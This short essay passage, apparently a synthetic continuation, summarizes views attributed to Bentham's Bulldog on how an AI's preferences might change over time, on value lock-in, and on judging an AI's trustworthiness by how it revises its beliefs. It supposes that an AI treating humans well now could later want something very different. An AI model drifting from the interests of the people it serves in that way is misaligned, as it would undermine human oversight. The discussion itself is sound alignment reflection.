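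Even perfect knowledge of an AI's present motives wouldn't tell us how they will change. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs whose preferences change only for good reasons, and who don't want to lock in whatever they currently value. Such an AI might treat humans well now but want something very different after a thousand years of philosophy. To trust it, humans would have to judge how it changes its mind, for instance by watching whether it gives up convenient beliefs as readily as inconvenient ones.

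Bentham's Bulldog also thinks current AIs don't have consistent and stable preferences over time. If so, they don't yet have a lasting disposition for any test to reveal.
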